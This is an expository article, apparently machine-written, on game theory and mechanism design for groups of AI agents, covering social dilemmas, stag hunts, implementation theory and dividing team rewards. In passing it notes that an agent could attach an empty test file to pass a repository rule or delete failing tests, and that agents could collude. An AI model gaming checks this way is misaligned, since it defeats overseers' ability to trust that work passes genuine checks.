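# Designing Rewards, Permissions and Communication for Groups of AI Agents

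## Games, equilibria and the three things a designer can set

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or spending money. When several agents work in the same place, the result depends on all their actions together, and agents that each do their own job well can still leave everyone worse off. Research on preventing this draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set the rules under which people or programs make such choices. The designer is whoever sets the rewards, permissions and communication rules for the agents. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. One party may play both roles, or the designer may be a third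 party, such as the company that hosts the agents' work.

Groups of agents are easiest to observe in software development. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes a dataset of over 456,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents across 61,000 repositories. When several agents work on one codebase, two may pick up the same task, or one may redo a fix that another already finished.

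### Two agents and some tests

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, share a codebase. Each builds its own feature and gains 1 unit from finishing it. Each can also write tests, which are small programs that check whether its feature still works after somebody changes the surrounding code. Writing the tests takes 1 unit of the author's time and computation. It saves the other agent 2 units, because that agent builds on the feature and would otherwise spend longer finding its bugs. Assume the tests save their author nothing.

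An agent's *action* is its choice to write tests or skip them. In the model, each agent tries to maximize its *payoff*, which starts at 1, falls by 1 if it writes tests, and rises by 2 if the other agent does. The two agents' choices give four joint outcomes, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B writes tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes tests** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips tests** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

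If B writes tests, A gets 2 by writing and 3 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by writing and 1 by skipping. If A expects B to write with probability p, writing brings A 2p on average and skipping brings 1 + 2p, so skipping is better for any p. Skipping is therefore A's *dominant* action, meaning one that beats every alternative whatever the others do. The same is true for B, so both skip and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both wrote tests.

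A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint behaviour from which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. If both agents skip tests, they are in equilibrium, since an agent that switched to writing them would drop from 1 to 0. If both write tests, they are not, since either could move from 2 to 3 by skipping them. Nor are they in equilibrium if only one writes tests, because that agent would do better to stop. A Nash equilibrium can therefore be bad for every agent in it, since the definition only considers what one agent could gain by changing alone.

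A *social dilemma* is a game in which each agent gains by defecting, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The tests game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, the best-known kind, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other. Here "cooperating" means writing tests and "defecting" means skipping them, with no praise or blame implied. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work on one codebase, uses the word differently. Its glossary defines cooperation as work towards a shared goal in which one agent may altruistically help another beyond its own responsibilities. The payoffs in the table already include any altruism, so if A cared about B's time, A's payoff would reflect that.

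Any cost c to the author and benefit b to the other agent produce the same dilemma, as long as b > c > 0. The assumption that the author gets nothing back matters more. If tests saved their own author more than c, each agent would write them unprompted, and plenty of real testing is like that. The dilemma concerns the part of the work that benefits someone else. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies a similar game with language-model agents, in which one agent bears a private cost to acquire information that helps another. The experimenters measure separately whether the agent acquires the information, whether it passes the information on, what the other agent does with it and how the team fares.

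In general, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add information, what each player knows, as a fourth element. A strategy may be a single action, or a *mixed* strategy that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. In symbols, a combination s\* is a Nash equilibrium if

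u_i(s\*_i, s\*_−i) ≥ u_i(s_i, s\*_−i)

for every agent i and every alternative strategy s_i, where u_i is agent i's payoff and s\*_−i stands for what all the others do. Hao and colleagues also define an agent's *deviation gain*, the most it could add to its payoff by changing its behaviour alone. When both agents write tests, each has a deviation gain of 1. When both skip, the gain is 0. A designer who wants tests therefore has to change something until the gain at "both write" falls to zero, and even then that outcome may be one equilibrium among several and not the only one.

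Agents can also fail together when neither has a motive to defect. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent that writes a lookup function and another that writes the code calling it. The function returns a list, but the caller expects a dictionary, which stores the same data differently. The two changes merge cleanly, and the program breaks. If a match is worth 2 to each agent and a mismatch is worth 0, then "both use a list" and "both use a dictionary" are both Nash equilibria, and the agents have no preference between them. The difficulty is that each agent has to choose before it knows what the other has chosen. A fine for defecting would not help in this situation, which game theorists call a coordination game.

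Both of these games end after one choice, but a software project involves many. A *Markov game* is played over a series of changing states. The state might be the current codebase, including its bugs. At each step every agent picks an action, and the actions together determine each agent's reward and, perhaps with some chance involved, the next state. Instead of a single action, each agent chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action (or a mix of actions) to every state. It aims for the largest total reward over time, usually with each later step counting for a little less. In this game, skipping tests also leaves more bugs in the next state. Whether that harm outweighs the 1 unit saved depends on how many of those bugs the skipping agent will run into itself and how heavily the future counts. A Nash equilibrium is defined as before, with policies in place of actions.

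### Choosing the rules

Game theorists mostly take the game as given and ask what the players will do. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose a game's rules to get a desired outcome. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, called it the "engineering" side of economic theory, in which the designer starts from the outcome and asks whether any institution could produce it.

Mechanism design grew out of a debate over planned economies that peaked in the 1930s. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that central planning, done properly, could match free markets, while Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. By Maskin's account, onlookers such as the economist Leonid Hurwicz found the debate frustrating because neither side had defined terms like "decentralization" or had the mathematics to settle it. Myerson (2007) recounts in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* that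 Hayek did contribute one lasting idea, that information about what people want and have is scattered among them, so we should compare institutions by how well they communicate it.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a central point, and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. In 1972 he added the notion of *incentive compatibility*, which holds when each participant does best by reporting truthfully and acting as asked. In *The design of resource allocation mechanisms*, Arrow and Hurwicz (2011) explain that "design" means treating the structure of the economic system as an unknown to solve for. Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the 2007 prize.

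Myerson names the two problems that incentive compatibility has to address. *Moral hazard* is the problem of getting people to make an effort that others can't easily monitor. *Adverse selection* is the problem of getting them to share private information honestly. The tests game involves moral hazard if nobody can readily tell good tests from useless ones. It involves adverse selection if only the agent knows how long its tests would take and the designer excuses any agent that says they would take a long time.

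### Rewards, permissions and communication

A designer of AI agents can change a game like this one in three ways. Rewards set what an agent gains or loses from an action, permissions determine which actions it can take, and communication changes what agents know when they choose.

The first thing a designer can set is rewards. Suppose the designer charges an agent 2 units whenever it merges a feature without tests. If its partner writes tests, skipping them brings the agent 3 − 2 = 1, while writing them brings 2. If its partner skips tests, skipping brings 1 − 2 = −1, while writing brings 0. Writing is now the dominant action, so both agents write tests and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 1 would make writing dominant, but a charge of exactly 2 also equals the loss that skipping causes the other agent. If one module is so tangled that its tests would cost 3, the agent responsible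 for it will skip them and pay the charge. That is the better result, because the tests would save the other agent only 2.

A permission is a limit, enforced outside the agent, on which actions it can take. The designer might set the repository to reject every feature that arrives without tests. If both agents are to finish their features, this removes the row and column for skipping, so only the cell with 2 and 2 remains. The agent with the tangled module must then write tests too, which leaves the pair worse off. The repository also can't reject violations it can't detect, so an agent could attach a test file that checks nothing, with almost no effort, and get nearly the payoff it used to get from skipping.

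A line in the agents' instructions such as "always write tests" is a stated rule, which an agent has been told but can break. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) separates legal strategies from illegal ones and calls the game that contains both the "true game", because it is the one people actually play. An outcome may be a Nash equilibrium among the legal strategies but not in the true game, because somebody profits from an illegal strategy. Hurwicz's examples of enforcement that needs no guard include spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and exile on an island without a boat, too far out to swim. The spikes change the payoff from leaving, while the island removes the option.

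Communication helps most in the coordination game. If the first agent can announce "this function returns a dictionary" before the second writes its code, the second has good reason to believe it, since both want to match. Communication doesn't remove the incentive to skip in the tests game, where A would still gain 1 by skipping even if it knew for certain that B would write tests. Communication also includes what the designer lets each agent see. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies failures caused by stale information when separate agents write their changes in parallel, and compares them with agents that can see each other's completed work. *Before the Pull Request* presents grite, a tool that gives agents a shared record of tasks and "advisory leases", which are claims on a task that the other agents can see. These leases count as communication because they are only advisory,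 whereas a lease that locked the other agents out would be a permission.

Real systems combine rewards, permissions and communication. Mediratta and colleagues describe a coordination strategy by four choices: when each agent acts, what it can observe, whether and how it can send messages, and how the separate changes become one final codebase. The middle two are communication. Making one agent wait until another has finished is a permission that depends on time. The last choice is harder to classify. A merge procedure that can repair conflicting edits changes the outcome of a given pair of actions, so it is closer to a reward than to a permission or communication.

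### Whose agents, and what kind

If a single principal owns both features, that principal cares about the total, which is 4 when both agents write tests and 2 when neither does. In that case, the principal created the dilemma by crediting each agent only for its own feature, and can change the credit or give both jobs to one agent.

When A and B have different principals, A's principal collects 3 if A skips and B writes, and has no complaint. Possibly no one has authority over both agents' rewards, while the owner of the repository still decides which changes to accept and what each agent can see. The options for changing the game therefore depend on who controls what. Sometimes the principals have to do the designing themselves, as in Maskin's example of a home buyer and a builder who negotiate the contract that will bind them both.

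Different principals need not have opposed interests, though. In another example from Mediratta and colleagues, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants the option of descending order. Each tells only their own agent. Both agents replace the same line of code, and although each version does what its developer asked, the two conflict. A single planner given both requests would have written one line that satisfied both. Mediratta and colleagues call such settings multi-agent "by necessity". They argue that pooling requests from thousands of developers in one planner would create a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

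Agents also differ in how their behaviour is formed, so "reward" can mean different things. An agent trained by reinforcement learning plays the game many times and adjusts its policy to raise a numerical score that the designer has written. The charge of 2 therefore helps shape its policy. A language-model agent's behaviour has already been formed by earlier training, and the designer usually states its goal in a prompt, the text that the model works from. The model has to interpret a sentence such as "You lose 2 points for every feature without tests". Reading that sentence does not retrain the model, and experiments are needed to find out what it responds to. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) similarly warns against conflating two uses of language models: writing numerical reward functions on which other agents train, and acting as agents that coordinate by talking. Language-model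 agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning do overlap, since developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, sometimes in games against each other.

Language-model agents are convenient for experiments because the same model can read a description of any game. *CoopEval* (2026) points out that reinforcement-learning agents must be purpose-built for each mechanism, so it is hard to say what "the same" agent would be under different rules. With language models, *CoopEval* can test the same six models on every combination of four families of mechanisms and four social dilemmas. The drawback is that a language model's possible actions include any text it can produce. The table for A and B lists two actions each, but a real agent could also write half the tests, persuade the other agent to write them, or delete the ones that fail.

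Hurwicz treated players' preferences as fixed, so legislators could affect payoffs only indirectly, by changing what people were allowed to do and what followed from it. Whoever trains an AI agent can also shape its preferences to some extent, but a designer who rents a finished model mostly can't. For this reason, Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, distinguishes the rules of an institution, the capacities of its agents, and the objectives and decision rules of the particular population that fills its roles. Behaviour depends on all three, so rules that agents are able to follow may still work badly with one population. With engineered agents, even the number of players can be unclear. A copy of agent A might count as a new participant with its own account, as extra capacity licensed from A's owner, or as a successor that shares A's obligations. In Gurney's simulation, all three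 interpretations produced an identical technical trace and differed only in who existed, who owned the copy, who owed the work and who got paid.

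## What it means for the intended outcome to be stable

A penalty of 2 units for skipping tests left the two coding agents with a single equilibrium, in which both write tests. Rules seldom remove every other equilibrium. Often they make the intended outcome an equilibrium but leave a worse one in place, and whether the intended outcome is "stable" then depends on which of four meanings the word has.

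*Partial implementation* means that the intended outcome is one equilibrium of the mechanism, perhaps among others. *Full implementation* means that every equilibrium gives the intended outcome. A *strong equilibrium* is a joint behaviour that no group of agents, of any size, can abandon together and all gain. An outcome is robust to small mistakes if each agent still does best by playing its part when the others occasionally take the wrong action by accident. A proof of partial implementation doesn't establish any of the other three properties.

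### The stag hunt

The *stag hunt* game illustrates the difference between these claims. Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. A stag hunter gets 4 if the other hunts stag too and 0 otherwise, and a hare hunter gets 3 either way. Two coding agents face the same choice if each can either keep patching an old interface or move its module to a new shared one, which is worthless unless both move.

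| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the designer wants both agents to hunt stag. If B hunts stag, A gets 4 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, and likewise for B, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium. If B hunts hare, A gets 0 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so both hunting hare is an equilibrium too. The designer has achieved partial but not full implementation. As with the list and the dictionary, A wants to match B and has to guess what B will do.

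If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag brings A 4p on average and hunting hare brings 3, so A prefers stag only if p is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4, A is indifferent, which gives a third equilibrium where each agent hunts stag with probability 3/4 and hare otherwise. Each agent then averages 3, the same as it would get for certain by hunting hare, and there is a 3/8 chance that one of them gets nothing.

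### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Game theorists rank the outcomes in two ways, which *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language-model agents in stag hunts, traces to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if it gives every agent more than the other equilibria do, so both hunting stag is payoff dominant. It is *risk dominant* if it is the safer choice for agents that are unsure of each other. In a two-agent game with symmetric payoffs, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner equally likely to take either action. With p = 1/2, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3, so both hunting hare is risk dominant. Multiplying the two agents' losses from deviating alone gives the same answer, because the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant, and the product is 1 × 1 at stag and 3 × 3 at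 hare.

A designer can change which equilibrium is risk dominant without removing either. If the reward for hunting hare were h instead of 3, an agent would hunt stag whenever p was above h/4, so for any h below 2, both hunting stag would be risk dominant as well as better for both agents. Both hunting hare would remain an equilibrium for any h above 0.

Neither ranking reliably predicts what players will do. In *Implementation Theory*, Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) note that behaviour in experiments depends even on details that ought not to matter, such as the labels on the strategies, so explaining the mechanism to the agents may be an important part of designing it. Language-model agents may be just as sensitive. *CoopEval* included a stag hunt as a check alongside its social dilemmas, and two of its six models, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5.2 (2025), regularly struggled to find and play the better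 equilibrium. The experimenters ran each combination of models only three times, so this is more a warning about those particular models than a precise measurement. Repetition, reputation and mediators solved the problem for GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen-30B, but contracts did not, perhaps because they gave the weaker models more to reason about.

Cooperation can be harder to sustain in larger groups because each agent relies on more of the others, an effect that a two-agent game doesn't show. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a stag hunt in which four agents get 10 each if all of them hunt stag, and 3 for hare. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses ten agents, with 20 for a successful stag hunt and 12 for hare. If each of the other nine hunts stag independently with probability q, the hunt succeeds with probability q⁹, so a tenth agent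 should join only if 20q⁹ > 12, which requires q above 94%. If the other nine were copies of one model that always made the same choice, a 60% chance that they hunted stag would be enough. The experiment's instructions also tell the agents that everyone earns "far more" when the group coordinates on stag, which could by itself determine which equilibrium they reach.

### How much a bad equilibrium costs

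The *price of anarchy* is the best total payoff the agents could reach divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. The *price of stability* divides the same best total by the total at the best equilibrium. In the two-agent stag hunt, the best equilibrium is both hunting stag, which gives the best possible total of 8, so the price of stability is 8/8 = 1. Both hunting hare gives 6, so the price of anarchy is 8/6, or about 1.33. The equilibrium with random choices also totals 6 on average, and no equilibrium can give less, because each agent can always secure 3 by hunting hare. Some papers invert the ratio, which would make the price of anarchy 0.75 in this game. In the tests game without a charge, the only equilibrium gives 2 out of a possible 4, so both prices are 2.

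When the designer's intended outcome also has the highest total payoff, partial implementation makes the price of stability equal 1, and full implementation makes the price of anarchy equal 1. As the three stag hunts show, the price of anarchy does not measure how hard the good equilibrium is to reach.

| Stag hunt | Agents | Stag if all join | Hare | Each other agent must hunt stag with probability above | Price of anarchy |
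|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 1.33 |
| *Byzantine Cheap Talk* | 4 | 10 | 3 | 67% | 3.33 |
| *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* | 10 | 20 | 12 | 94% | 1.67 |

Agents in the four-agent game lose the most from a bad equilibrium and can reach the good one most easily. The price of anarchy also omits the losses of agents that reach no equilibrium. For example, if nine of the ten agents hunt stag and one hunts hare, the group's total payoff is 12, a tenth of what it would get if they all hunted hare.

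A designer that can't make every equilibrium ideal may still be able to limit how bad the worst one is. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal that pays each of several agents a share of their joint reward. The reward is *submodular* if each extra action adds less the more the agents are already doing. For such rewards, any contract with a good equilibrium can be turned into another contract under which every equilibrium gives the principal at least a fixed fraction of the original benefit, however many agents there are. The guarantee also covers the wider class of equilibria that learning agents typically reach. However, the fraction may be well below 1, and the guarantee fails for a somewhat broader class of rewards called XOS, where the reward is the highest of several simple sums. In some XOS cases,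 every contract leaves an equilibrium that falls far short of the best one available.

### Groups and mistakes

Both agents hunting stag is a strong equilibrium, because 4 is the most that anyone can get. Both hunting hare is not, since the pair could switch to stag together and gain 1 each. Letting agents deviate as a group therefore helps the designer in the stag hunt, but it hurts the designer in other games.

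Suppose the designer rewards two reviewing agents for reporting each other's faults, using the payoffs of the tests game, with reporting in place of skipping tests and keeping quiet in place of writing them. Reporting is then dominant, so the designer has full implementation. But both agents would gain by agreeing to keep quiet, so the only equilibrium isn't a strong one. Each agent would be tempted to break this agreement, and a weaker requirement, *coalition-proofness*, ignores group deviations that would break down in this way. It offers little assurance if the agents can hold each other to a deal.

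Ten agents can form 1,023 different groups, so checking every group takes work. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey compiled with help from language models, reports an analysis of payment schemes when agents can collude. If each agent's pay depends on what all of them do, carrying out the plan can be the dominant choice for every group. If each agent's pay depends only on its own action, the designer may have to pay extra, and the number of constraints in calculating the smallest sufficient extra payment grows exponentially with the number of agents. A principal that sees only the combined result can't detect a group that reshuffles the work among its members.

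Suppose an agent that means to hunt stag accidentally hunts hare with probability ε. Its partner then averages 4(1 − ε) by hunting stag, which beats the 3 it would get by hunting hare as long as ε is below 1/4. The outcome where both hunt hare remains stable at much higher error rates, because a hare hunter gains by switching only if its partner accidentally hunts stag more than three-quarters of the time. In the ten-agent game, an error rate of about 5.5% is enough to make hunting stag the worse choice.

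*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) shows this fragility in trained agents. In a stag hunt played over changing states, agents with little risk aversion learned to hunt stag together and reached team returns near 60, while strongly risk-averse agents settled on hare, with returns near 20. When the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters lost much of their return and the hare hunters kept most of theirs. *Be Careful Who You Trust* cites a 1993 result that persistent small shocks can, in the long run, select the risk-dominant equilibrium. Roughly, over a quarter of a large population must make errors to tip it from stag to hare, and over three-quarters must do so to tip it back. The paper notes that such theories don't establish that language-model agents adjust their beliefs this way.

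Some equilibria fail if agents have even a tiny chance of making a mistake. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a designer that asks at least three agents to report what they all know, and ignores any lone dissenter. Say three agents know whether a software release is safe, and the designer follows the majority. Truthful reports from all three are an equilibrium, because no agent can change the result alone. A unanimous lie is an equilibrium for the same reason. If each agent occasionally misreports by accident, though, a single report sometimes decides the result. If all three want the designer to get the right answer, each then does better by reporting truthfully, and the unanimous lie collapses. If all three want the release to go ahead regardless, the truthful equilibrium collapses whenever the release is unsafe. Game theorists call an equilibrium *trembling-hand perfect* if it holds up against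 some pattern of increasingly rare mistakes.

### Maskin monotonicity

In the stag hunt, the designer knows which outcome it wants, so it could prohibit hunting hare. Full implementation is harder when the right outcome depends on a *state*, a fact that the agents know and the designer doesn't. Maskin gives the example of an energy authority that must choose one energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their rankings of the sources, best first, depend on how much they care about the future.

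| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| **State 2** | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, because both consumers rank that fuel second in that state. It can't reliably learn the state by asking them. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and would always report state 2, while Bob prefers oil to gas in both and would always report state 1. If the authority flips a coin when they disagree, it chooses the right fuel half the time.

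In Maskin's mechanism, Alice chooses top or bottom and Bob chooses left or right. Top-left gives oil, top-right coal, bottom-left nuclear power and bottom-right gas. In state 1, left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is top, which gives oil. In state 2, bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is right, which gives gas. Each state has exactly one equilibrium, which gives the outcome the authority wants, although the authority never learns the state directly.

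Some goals rule out any such mechanism. Take an outcome that the goal selects in one state, and move to another state in which that outcome has not fallen in any agent's ranking relative to any other outcome. A goal is *Maskin monotonic* if it always selects the outcome in the second state too. In symbols, if F(θ) is the set of outcomes that the goal selects in state θ, then a ∈ F(θ) must imply a ∈ F(θ′) whenever

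u_i(a, θ) ≥ u_i(b, θ) implies u_i(a, θ′) ≥ u_i(b, θ′)

for every agent i and every outcome b. Maskin proved that a goal must be monotonic if any mechanism is to implement it fully in Nash equilibrium. The authority's goal passes, because oil drops below coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking between state 1 and state 2, and gas drops in Bob's ranking on the way back.

In a modified version of the example, Bob ranks nuclear, oil, coal, gas in both states. Alice ranks gas, oil, coal, nuclear in state 1 and gas, oil, nuclear, coal in state 2. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear in state 2. The only difference between the two states' rankings is the order of coal and nuclear for Alice, who ranks both below oil. Oil has not fallen in anyone's ranking, yet the authority no longer wants it in state 2, so the goal fails monotonicity.

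No mechanism can work here. If one did, it would have a pair of strategies that gives oil and is an equilibrium in state 1. Bob's ranking is the same in state 2, so he still has no reason to change his strategy. Alice prefers only gas to oil in state 2, so she would change hers only if that got her gas. But she also preferred gas to oil in state 1, so if she could get it that way, the pair would not have been an equilibrium there. The pair is therefore an equilibrium in state 2 too, and it gives oil when the authority wants nuclear power. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) states the condition in terms of a "whistle-blower". Whenever two states call for different outcomes, some agent must prefer an alternative to the old outcome in the new state but not in the old one. Alice is a whistle-blower in the original example, but the changed example has none.

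With three or more agents, monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), which Maskin had circulated since 1977, adds only *no veto power*, which means the goal must allow any outcome that all agents but one rank first. In the standard mechanism, as Maskin and Sjostrom describe it, every agent reports a state, an outcome and a number. If all agree, and the outcome is right for the state they report, the designer carries it out. A lone dissenter gets the outcome it proposes only if it would like that outcome no better than the agreed one in the state the others reported, so it can't gain by dissenting when the others report the true state. If all the agents agree on a false state that leads to a wrong outcome, monotonicity guarantees that at least one of them can gain by dissenting. Two agents would not be enough, because the designer couldn't tell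 which of them had departed from the truth.

If more than one agent dissents, the numbers the agents chose determine whose proposal wins, so most agents want to change their number. According to *Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima* (2021), critics object that such number games have no equilibrium. The paper shows that if the designer can use lotteries and payments, a finite mechanism can fully implement any monotonic goal, even when agents may choose at random.

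A designer who assumes that agents avoid certain equilibria, such as those that aren't trembling-hand perfect, can often implement goals that fail monotonicity. Maskin and Sjostrom caution that a designer can't freely choose how its agents will reason. They also note that no such assumption helps with a goal that depends on how strongly agents prefer one outcome to another, unless that strength is reflected in their rankings, as it can be when outcomes include payments. *Price & Choose* (2022) cites work showing that, when agents move in turn, a mechanism for a non-monotonic goal gains another equilibrium if their shared knowledge is slightly imperfect. It also proves that its own mechanism, which implements a non-monotonic goal, stays efficient when players only approximately maximize their payoffs.

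### Reading a proof of partial implementation

Much published work proves only partial implementation, largely because of the *revelation principle*. If a mechanism has an equilibrium in which each agent's behaviour depends only on its own private information, then another mechanism exists that asks agents for that information directly and has a truthful equilibrium with the same outcome. Researchers can therefore look for the best mechanism among truthful ones, which greatly simplifies the mathematics. But the principle does not rule out untruthful equilibria in the same mechanism.

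Many models also assume that agents will favour the designer whenever they have a choice. Novikov describes a research tradition, begun in the Soviet Union, that adopts this "benevolence hypothesis" by default. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, instead study how much a designer on a fixed budget can improve its payoff at the best equilibrium and at the worst, and find both problems computationally hard. In one of their examples, a designer wants a robot to deliver goods, but the robot has no rewards of its own, so it is indifferent between all routes. It can therefore shuttle forever between the starting point and a corridor under maintenance, delivering nothing, and still be in equilibrium. Najib and Perelli call a gain at the best equilibrium a "weak" improvement, whereas Maskin and Sjostrom's "weak implementation" requires every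 equilibrium outcome to be acceptable, so readers can't tell from the word alone which claim a paper proves.

Sometimes the proof relies on the bad equilibrium. *CoopEval* proves that contracts and mediators can sustain cooperation, but the proof uses the threat of a return to defection, and universal defection remains stable under both. In other cases the extra equilibria are a side effect. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) considers a contract that pays only one agent. In one equilibrium, that agent works and the others do nothing. But the others may also take actions that cost them nothing, which can change what the paid agent wants to do.

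If a designer has a proof of partial implementation and the agents maximize the payoffs it assumes, the designer can conclude that no agent gains by deviating from the intended outcome while the others keep to it. This can be enough when one principal starts all the agents with the same instructions, or when they already behave as intended and the designer wants them to continue. The proof does not show that agents starting from scratch will reach the outcome, or that agents will return to it after a run of mistakes. The designer can calculate how confident each agent must be that the others will play their part, as with the 3/4 in the stag hunt, and run trials to measure how often they do.

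## Dividing a shared reward among agents

When several agents serve one designer and produce one joint result, the designer has a single number for the whole team and must turn it into a reward for each member. Call the result G and the number of agents n. Under a *team reward*, every agent gets G. Under an *equal split*, every agent gets G/n. Under a *difference reward*, agent i gets

D_i = G − G_−i

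where G_−i is the result that the team would have had without agent i.

### Two agents and two sites

Suppose agents A and B watch two websites for outages. The designer values each watched site at 1, and a second watcher on the same site adds nothing. In the table, A's reward comes first.

| A watches | B watches | Result | Team reward | Equal split | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
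| Site 1 | Site 2 | 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Site 1 | Nothing | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Site 1 | Site 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

Suppose agent A watches site 1. If agent B watches nothing, A does all the useful work. If B also watches site 1, A is redundant. A team reward gives both agents 1 in either case, so A gets the same reward whether or not it is useful, and B is rewarded even when it is idle. An equal split has the same defect. The difference reward gives A 1 when it is useful and 0 when it is redundant.

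The difference reward doesn't give agents a stronger incentive than the team reward, though. Agent i can't affect G_−i, so any change in its behaviour changes D_i and G by the same amount. If both agents are watching site 1 and A moves to site 2, A's team reward rises from 1 to 2 and its difference reward from 0 to 1. Its share under the equal split rises by only ½, but that is still a gain. As long as actions carry no penalty for the agents, all three rules have the same equilibria. The difference reward only gives each agent more information about its own part in the result.

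In the last row of the table, the difference rewards add up to 0, although the agents have covered a site worth 1. This is because the site stays covered if either agent is removed, but not if both are. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, proved that when agents interact like this, no single number per agent can account for the value of every possible group. An agent's contribution depends on who is already there. If A arrives first, it adds 1 and B adds 0, and if B arrives first, the reverse holds. The *Shapley value* averages each agent's contribution over all orders of arrival, which gives each agent ½.

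Difference rewards can also add up to more than the result is worth. If a site were worth 2 but needed one agent to detect outages and another to restart the server, each agent's difference reward would be 2, and their rewards would total 4.

### Holmstrom's theorem

The three rules stop being equivalent once effort subtracts from an agent's reward. Suppose working subtracts 1 from an agent's reward and adds 3 to the team's output, which n agents split equally. An agent that works gets back 3/n. With two agents that is 1.5, so working is worthwhile. With three it is 1, and the agent is indifferent. With four it is 0.75, so an agent loses 0.25 by working, whatever the others do. With more than three agents, none of them works, although four agents that all worked would each end up with 12/4 − 1 = 2.

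Changing how the reward is divided won't help if each agent's reward depends only on total output and the rewards always add up to it. Suppose all n agents are working and one stops, so that output falls by 3. The designer sees only the total and can't tell who stopped. To deter every agent, the designer must therefore cut each agent's reward by at least 1, the amount an agent saves by stopping. The total reward must then fall by at least n, but it equals output, so it falls by exactly 3. If n is more than 3, no such rule can keep everyone working.

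This is a simple case of a theorem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982). The theorem assumes that effort varies continuously, that output rises smoothly with each agent's effort without increasing returns, and that each agent's cost of effort rises at least in proportion to that effort. Under these assumptions, no rule that always divides the whole output among two or more agents, based only on total output, makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

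The limit drops from three agents to one because, at the efficient level, the last bit of effort adds to output only what it costs. An agent will make that effort only if it keeps all of the extra output, and two agents can't both keep all of it. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, warns that this argument covers only smooth rules, and a designer could choose a rule under which pay jumps at some level of output. His full proof covers those rules too, using the same counting as in the example.

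The loss from an equal split grows with the size of the team. If an agent's effort a adds a to output and costs a²/2, the efficient effort is 1, and ten agents would gain a total of 5 after costs. Under an equal split, each agent chooses an effort of 1/10, and their total gain is 0.95.

The solution is to pay out less than the whole output. In the earlier case, where working costs an agent 1 and adds 3 to output, ten agents could each get 2 if output reaches 30 and nothing otherwise. If all ten work, each ends up with 1, and someone outside the team keeps the remaining 10 of output. If one agent stops working, the team misses the target and that agent gets 0. Holmstrom argued that this gives the principal a new role, running schemes that don't balance the budget. He suggested that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate therefore have an advantage over partnerships that share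 out everything they make.

The scheme has two weaknesses. First, it achieves only partial implementation. An agent that works alone can't reach the target and loses 1, so nobody working is also an equilibrium. Second, the outside party keeps 10 if the team succeeds and 27 if a single agent stops, so it would profit from bribing one agent to stop. A bribe of a little over 1 would be enough.

Measuring more than one dimension of output can make a balanced budget workable again. *Joint Production in Teams* considers output with m dimensions and n agents who can each choose several kinds of effort. Except in special cases, a balanced scheme can induce efficient effort if and only if the total number of effort choices divided by n − 1 is less than m. For ten agents with one effort choice each, 10/9 is less than 2, so two measures are enough. For two agents, the designer needs three. Additional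 measures may help because slacking by different agents can affect output differently, for example in the number of features finished or bugs found, so the designer can sometimes tell who is not to blame.

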